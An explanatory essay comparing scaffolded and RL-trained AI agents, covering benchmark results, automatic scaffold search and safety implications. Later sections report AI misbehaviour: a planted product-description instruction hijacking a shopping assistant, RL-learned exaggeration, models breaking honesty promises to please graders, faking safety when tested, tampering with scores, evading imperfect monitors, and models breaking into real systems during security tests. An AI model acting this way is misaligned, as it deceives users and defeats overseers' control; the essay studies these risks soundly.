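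This is evidence against the claim in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that much of the recent gain in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It doesn't refute the claim because, as METR points out, people mostly use these products interactively and check the work along the way, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering more help when there was no user to reply.

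Other tests have found much larger scaffold effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of coding problems in SWE-agent but only 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. Gaps like these may reflect a poor fit between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han mention another scaffold that scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to a benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they connected it fully. A bad scaffold can prevent a model from using most of its ability, even if several good scaffolds perform about equally well.

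Most of this evidence concerns programming, where good scaffolds are plentiful. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings of models are under different scaffolds, with higher numbers meaning more similar rankings. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark. Both estimates are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that the coding results hold for other kinds of tasks.

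### Models that learned inside one scaffold

Comparing two scaffolds on the same model may still favor one of them. If developers trained the model inside one scaffold, it learned habits suited to that scaffold, such as how to format a command. Any change in performance after a swap then reflects both the quality of the new scaffold and how poorly those habits fit it.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured this drawback for open models that other teams had fine-tuned for software engineering. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that two of these models and their base models solved. Both fine-tuning teams collected their training trajectories in the OpenHands scaffold.

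| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model's score fell 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's score collapsed in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the format of its commands. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this dependence on the scaffold to fine-tuning, since the models' scores before fine-tuning vary by fewer points across scaffolds.

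Qwen3-32B's score fell by nearly three-quarters from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, a steeper proportional fall than either fine-tuned model's. SWE-Lego's lead over Qwen3-32B was larger in mini-SWE-agent (30 points) than in OpenHands (24 points). Fine-tuning seems to have taught these models some general skill at fixing code, as well as some habits that work only in particular scaffolds.

Other training runs have differed in how much of the improvement carried over to different scaffolds. In *ReTerm* (2026), a small model trained in a ReAct scaffold beat its starting model in that scaffold and in three others. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a coding model after fine-tuning and RL scored 3.4 points higher than its starting model in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Training on varied formats doesn't guarantee similar results across scaffolds either. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a model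 that had learned from trajectories in many formats, and it scored 50.5% in OpenHands and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

METR found no advantage for Claude Code when it runs Anthropic's own models, and Liu and Han found at most a small one, even though Anthropic has optimised the scaffold for those models. This strengthens the case that scaffolds matter little for the best models on these tasks.

### Programs that search for better scaffolds

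People wrote all the scaffolds compared so far. The best evidence that scaffolds still matter comes from programs that improve them automatically.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses written reflection much as Reflexion does, but to produce lasting instructions for a whole type of task. GEPA runs an agent on a few training tasks, then gives a language model the full record, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and has it rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It keeps every prompt that is best on at least one task and chooses the next prompt to revise from these, so that one early success does not dominate the search.

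One prompt for answering HotpotQA questions began as a one-line instruction to write a second search query. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice that included searching for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the group-based RL method that DeepSeek used, on six sets of tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score was 45.2 with the starting prompts, 48.9 after RL and 54.9 with GEPA. RL used 24,000 attempts per task set, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. RL scored higher only on competition mathematics, by 38 to 32. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by nine points.

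The RL baseline in this comparison may have been weak. On HotpotQA, RL gained only one point from 24,000 attempts, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. Agrawal's team mostly trained a small set of added weights to save money, though training all the weights gave a similar result. GEPA also had written feedback, while RL had only a score. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting prompts can be the better use of a small budget, but not that it can match RL at full scale.

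*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that later comparisons are mixed, with RL ahead on some tasks. Prompts can also overfit. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a five-line prompt to 103 lines that appeared to contain details of particular training tasks, and the expanded prompt transferred badly to new tasks.

Newer systems rewrite the scaffold's code as well. In Lee, Nair and colleagues' *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and full records of earlier scaffolds, looks for the causes of their failures and writes new versions. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds without changing the model's weights. On three text-classification tasks, the resulting scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed one. In a related test, the best scaffold the coding agent found reached 56.7% when it could read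 the full records, but only 41.3% when it saw just code and scores.

The largest gains from scaffolds are in business software. *StarHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold found through a search using GPT-5.4 improved every other model tested. On ITBench, a set of IT-operations tasks, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 33.1% to 79.4%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, scored 50.8% in the original scaffold, so changing the scaffold helped more here than switching to the stronger model. These scores cover the whole benchmark, which may include tasks used to guide the search.

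Improving the scaffold helps less when a good one already exists. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that an automatically improved scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 78.0% in a neutral scaffold to 83.2%. But GPT-5.5 already scored 83.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, so the automatic search matched the work of OpenAI's engineers but barely improved on it.

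### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Even when training clearly improves an agent, researchers disagree about what the RL stage contributes. It might teach the model to solve new problems, or make it more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve after pretraining.

Researchers usually tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once. Suppose RL raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. The average single-attempt score rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

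In 2025, Yue and co-workers reported that models trained with RL did better than their starting models on one attempt, but that the lead shrank or reversed as the number of attempts grew (recounted in Kim, Seo and colleagues, *Elicitation or Expansion?*, 2026). These results suggested that RL had made the models succeed more often without widening the range of problems they could solve.

Kim and colleagues also summarise the replies. One team found a wider range after RL when it counted only answers with valid reasoning, which excludes lucky guesses. Another found a wider range when models could use tools. A third team's controlled experiments suggested that the result depends on the model's pretraining data and the difficulty of the RL tasks.

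If RL only brings out existing ability, Yao is right that priors matter more than the algorithm. But pretraining would then limit what the recipe can achieve, and "RL finally generalizes" would mean only that RL now makes models reliable at many things they could already do occasionally. If RL adds ability, developers can move beyond the priors by choosing the right training tasks. The controlled experiments suggest that RL can extend what a model learned in pretraining but still depends on it.

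Training that only makes an agent more reliable at each step can look like a new ability when the task is long. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, if errors are independent and it never recovers from one. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

Kim and colleagues applied the same test to automatically improved scaffolds and found a similar pattern. On a task of predicting criminal charges, a 20-billion-weight model with an improved scaffold scored 16 points higher than a 120-billion-weight model on one attempt. With 64 attempts, the larger model in its basic scaffold led by four points. Most of the small model's gain came from problems it had already solved at least once.

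But the improved scaffold also let the agent answer some questions it couldn't answer before. One HotpotQA question required the agent to identify the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for what the first search had turned up, which gave the model the information it had lacked, and the agent answered correctly 122 times.

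### Temporary help during training

Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, distinguishes between making a model into an agent and putting a model inside an agent. The first starts with the model and wraps prompts and tools around it. The second starts with the older problems of agent design, such as memory and planning, and uses the model where language helps. Some recent methods fit neither description, because they add instructions around a model to change its weights, then remove the instructions.

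Because group-based RL learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, these methods give the model hints that help some attempts succeed.

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to write such hints. The paper calls them "scaffolds", but they are only text in the training prompts. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reads the records of the smaller model's attempts, identifies why it is failing and proposes new hints. In ALFWorld, for example, the smaller model often put away only one of two objects, so GPT-5.5 added a strategy for finding and placing the second. The system tests new hints on separate tasks and shows them in at most half of the training groups, so that the smaller model also practises without help.

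After RL with hints, a model with 1.5 billion weights completed 93.9% of ALFWorld tasks once the hints were removed, 7.2 points more than after the same RL without hints. ReAct's best prompt had reached 71% with PaLM, a model 360 times larger, though PaLM had no training on these tasks. The smaller model did worse than with plain RL when new hints weren't tested, completing 79.8% of tasks, and when hints were shown in every group.

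In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and Tencent use a similar method. Their system adds advice for types of task where the model rarely succeeds, revises it as the model improves, and trims it once the model succeeds reliably. The finished agent works without the advice. They report results within about 3% of the best competing methods, with 25% to 50% fewer tokens. *WHALE* (2026) describes a way to improve both the weights and the scaffold by combining training with Meta-Harness's scaffold search.

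## What does each view imply about how dangerous agents would be built?

*Language Agents in the Digital World* (Yao and Narasimhan, 2023) listed four risks: fragile behaviour, malicious use, lost jobs and existential risk. An agent that deletes files or makes payments works fast and on a large scale, so a small mistake can do great damage before anyone notices. Criminals could use agents for phishing and attacks on websites. They could also plant malicious code in a website to make somebody else's harmless agent give away credit card numbers when it visits. Existential risk would come from agents that match people at most work, especially if people give them control over things in the world. Yao and Narasimhan thought this was the least understood of the four risks.

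They proposed addressing fragile behaviour through gradual release under human supervision, written rules for the agent, and formal guarantees about the worst it could do. They looked to regulation, such as licences for very large models, to address misuse, and to education to address job losses. They wanted to address existential risk through research into how models work internally and through agents that monitor other agents. They did not compare scaffolded agents with trained ones, and all four risks apply to both.

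In CoALA, Sumers and colleagues came closer to that comparison, noting that unreadable weights make a model's behaviour hard to analyse or control. They warned that an agent that learns new actions by writing to its own procedural memory could introduce bugs or "subvert its designers' intentions". They also considered it risky for an agent to change how it learns or makes decisions, and in 2023 they knew of no language agent that did so. Meta-Harness comes close, since it has a coding agent rewrite other agents' scaffolds. They advised developers to consider giving an agent only the actions its task requires, and to work out in advance the worst it could do with them.

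By CoALA's definitions, RL also writes to procedural memory, because it changes the weights. The warning about subverted intentions should therefore apply to training too, perhaps more strongly, since nobody can read the changes RL makes. This is an inference, as CoALA mentions the cost of fine-tuning and RL but not the danger.

*The Second Half* does not discuss danger, but if one recipe can train agents for almost any task, it could presumably train them for harmful ones or give them harmful habits by accident. The entries in the table are all inferences about what would follow if each view were right about where ability comes from.

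| | Ability mostly from the scaffold | Ability mostly from training |
|---|---|---|
| Who could build a dangerous agent | Anyone with some programming skill and access to a capable model | A developer with computing power, suitable tasks and a way to score them, then anyone who obtains the weights |
| When the danger appears | Often after release, when someone adds tools or a better scaffold | During training, often before release |
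| What an inspector could read | Goals, code, permissions, memory and plans | The same, plus the training tasks and rewards, but not the habits in the weights |
| How it would typically fail | It meets a situation its designer did not foresee, or follows a bad instruction | It does what earned reward in training instead of what its developers wanted |

### One shopping assistant, built two ways

CoALA's shopping assistant can add to its customer records but can't change its own code. Suppose a shop builds it around an off-the-shelf model and prompts it to find items that suit the customer. A supplier then hides a line in a product description that tells any AI to recommend that product first. The assistant complies and records that the customer likes the brand, so the bad advice continues on the next visit. An engineer who investigates can rule out changes to the assistant's code, find the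 hidden line and the false record, delete both and add a filter.

Now suppose the shop trains the assistant by RL, with a reward of 1 for each sale and 0 otherwise. At first it exaggerates a product's qualities in 5% of conversations. Customers buy in 12% of those conversations and in 10% of the honest ones. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of conversation in proportion to its sales rate, the odds of exaggeration rise by a fifth every round. After 10 rounds the assistant exaggerates in 25% of conversations, and after 20 rounds in 67%.

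Real training is messier than this, but it follows similar mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a description of how traits spread during RL and found that it matched the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z̄ is how common a trait is, w is the success of each individual, or here the reward of each attempt, and w̄ is the average success. A trait spreads whenever it goes along with reward, even if nobody meant to reward it. In the shop, the first round gives 0.00095/0.101, which takes exaggeration from 5% to 5.9%. Soubki and colleagues tested their version on language models trained with the same group-based method that DeepSeek used, and its estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

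The read-only rule does not help with the trained assistant. It limits what the assistant can do, while the exaggeration comes from the shop's own training program. The assistant is still prompted to suggest items that suit the customer, so an engineer who read only the scaffold would find nothing wrong. She would have to compare conversations with the actual products, or notice that the reward counts only sales. The shop could subtract returned goods from the reward, but training would then favour exaggerations that customers don't notice or don't bother to complain about.

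A scaffolded assistant could become just as pushy if the owner told it to sell as much as possible, or used a program like GEPA to improve its prompt with sales as the score. But the engineer could probably then find the pushy advice written in the prompt.

### Who could build one, and when

If scaffolds supply most of the ability, many people could build a dangerous agent as soon as a capable enough model exists. Voyager worked without access to GPT-4's weights, and the core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still watch for misuse and cut off access, but it can't once it has published the weights.

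Large-scale RL takes more money and expertise than scaffolding, so governments would have fewer developers to watch. But only the original developer needs those resources, because anyone who obtains the finished weights can run them in a simple scaffold. Narrower training is also much cheaper. FireAct, for example, fine-tuned its agents on 500 trajectories.

A better scaffold more than doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score on IT tasks without any change to the model. If someone found a comparable improvement for hacking a few months after a model's release, the developer's safety tests would have badly understated the danger. Some safety researchers argued in 2023 for improving scaffolds early because of this risk. They argued that companies would otherwise spend billions on models while neglecting scaffolds, and a small effort later could produce a sudden jump in ability.

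If the ability comes from training, it appears while the developer still controls the weights, which is a better time to discover it. But the developer has to test the model before using it internally, and the tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them.

### The case for scaffolded agents

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents are much easier to align than agents trained by RL. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted an RL agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, an agent learned to use keys to open chests in a place where keys were scarce. When it was moved to a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them as if they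 were valuable in themselves.

With a language agent, the designer can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has enough common sense not to flip a brick over instead. The scaffold also stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, so people or a less capable AI can check them for dangerous plans and shut the agent down if they find any.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the risk by adjusting figures from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Roughly, Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.4 that aligned systems are hard to build, 0.65 that misaligned ones then seek power in damaging ways, 0.4 that this grows until humans lose control, and 0.95 that the result is an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third figures by a factor of ten and halved the second, which gives 0.05%. With smaller cuts they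 got 1.9%. They chose the size of the cuts by judgement, without measurements, and the two results differ by a factor of nearly 40.

Their argument works best against RL agents that start with no knowledge of language. Today's trained agents belong to both of their categories, because they read a goal in English and were also trained with RL. Such an agent may understand the instruction about the bricks and still flip the brick if training rewarded that.

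Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a version of this worry, in which a future "GPT-10" develops its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. They answered that the model would not know that its output controlled an agent. Its weights would also stay fixed while the agent ran, so it could pursue a long plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first point is much less convincing now that developers train models inside the scaffolds they will use. The second is stronger, but it doesn't cover a habit that needs no plan, such as exaggerating whenever a customer hesitates.

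As a further safeguard, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested in the journal version that an agent might act only if, say, ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. This would catch random errors but do less about habits learned in training, because all ten copies would share them.

*On the future of language models* (2023), an essay on AI strategy, deals more directly with agents that mix the two approaches. A language model may act like an agent because it is imitating a person in its training text, because fine-tuning selected for that behaviour, or because a scaffold gave it a goal and asked for plans. The essay treats imitation as a minor concern but describes selection by fine-tuning as frightening, since people may not understand the resulting goals. With a scaffold, people can read the agent's thoughts and edit its goals. But a model that already has goals from fine-tuning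 may have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts, which makes the readable text less trustworthy.

The essay therefore recommends fine-tuning models to give honest and helpful answers, but not to succeed at whole tasks in the world. This conflicts with Yao's recipe, which trains agents on whole tasks. The essay also advises against searching intensively for the scaffold that scores best on a fixed set of tasks, because the search could introduce goal-directed behaviour in a form nobody can read. GEPA and Meta-Harness are searches of roughly this kind, although GEPA at least produces prompts in plain English.

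Another argument from 2023 was that a good scaffold lets a weaker model do the same job as a stronger one, and that a weaker model is less likely to deceive its developers. Other safety researchers expected companies to go beyond scaffolding and train agents on complicated tasks from start to finish, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to audit.

Competition was the main weakness in all these proposals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that if language agents fell behind RL agents, money would move to RL. The 2023 essay took seriously Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing power eventually overtake hand-built ones. It answered that developers could use the extra power to search among readable scaffolds, and might accept some loss of performance to keep them readable. By late 2026, Soubki and colleagues were describing RL as a standard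 stage of training, with the computing power spent on it growing rapidly.

Readable plans also do nothing to stop someone who wants the agent to cause harm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set deliberate misuse aside, but how easy a scaffold is to assemble matters most for misuse.

### Reward-seeking in trained models

A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing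 the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers trained this information into the models because putting it in the prompt might have looked like a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. With an early version of o3, the copy that had learned the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 as RL went on.

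The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It already broke them, and mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding tests of harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader.

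These results come from one model family without safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, so they can't be used to estimate how often released models behave this way. They show that a prompt can leave out what determines an agent's behaviour, which is a problem for the idea that written goals make agents safe. Reading the model's reasoning would not have caught every case either. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of records but acted to please them in 39% to 42%. Training pressure can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

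Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, seems to make this worse. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, versus 33 for the ordinary model. They also describe 2025 experiments, by MacDiarmid and co-workers and by another team, in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. Changing the training prompts so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicted with the instructions partly remedied this.

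A developer may not see such habits in a model's scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four small test environments with loopholes in the reward. Models learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to tamper with a score they could edit. Sometimes the ordinary performance score stayed level or rose as the shortcut spread. Some shortcuts survived further training or became harder to remove.

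The variety of tasks that helps RL generalize may also encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick for one game helps only in that game. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It leads to a similar prediction for more varied training with the same computing power. If that prediction holds for full-scale models, Yao's recipe becomes less safe as its training tasks become more varied, even though that variety is one of its main strengths.

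RL can also reward good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations, in fields such as health and education, to train models in truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. They tested whether this training carries over to situations unlike those in the training set. But a reward-seeking model could score as well on these situations as one that had acquired the traits.

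### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

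A working barrier between the models and the internet would have prevented the break-ins, whatever the models had learned. That supports CoALA's advice to limit an agent's actions according to the worst it could do. But the models also carried on despite evidence that the barrier had failed. Their recklessness could have come from RL that rewarded finishing tasks, from pretraining, or from a prompt that told them nothing was real, and the incidents alone don't show which.

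Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, blames training for a case known as the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. Baum analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, that success earns 1 and that getting caught costs 2. If the monitor catches a fraction d of violations, breaking the rule pays whenever

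0.8 − 2d > 0.3

which means whenever d is below 25%. A monitor that catches 40% of violations would at first discourage them. But some kinds of violation are harder to catch than others, and training favours those. As they become more common, the monitor's success rate falls, and below 25% the reward favours breaking the rule. Baum argues that such training encourages an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. More training can then make the agent less safe.

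Baum thinks separate safety training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one of them. It might explain a safety rule correctly when asked but ignore it during an attack. The analysis establishes that ordinary training can create this incentive, but not that the model in the Hugging Face incident learned to attack in this way.
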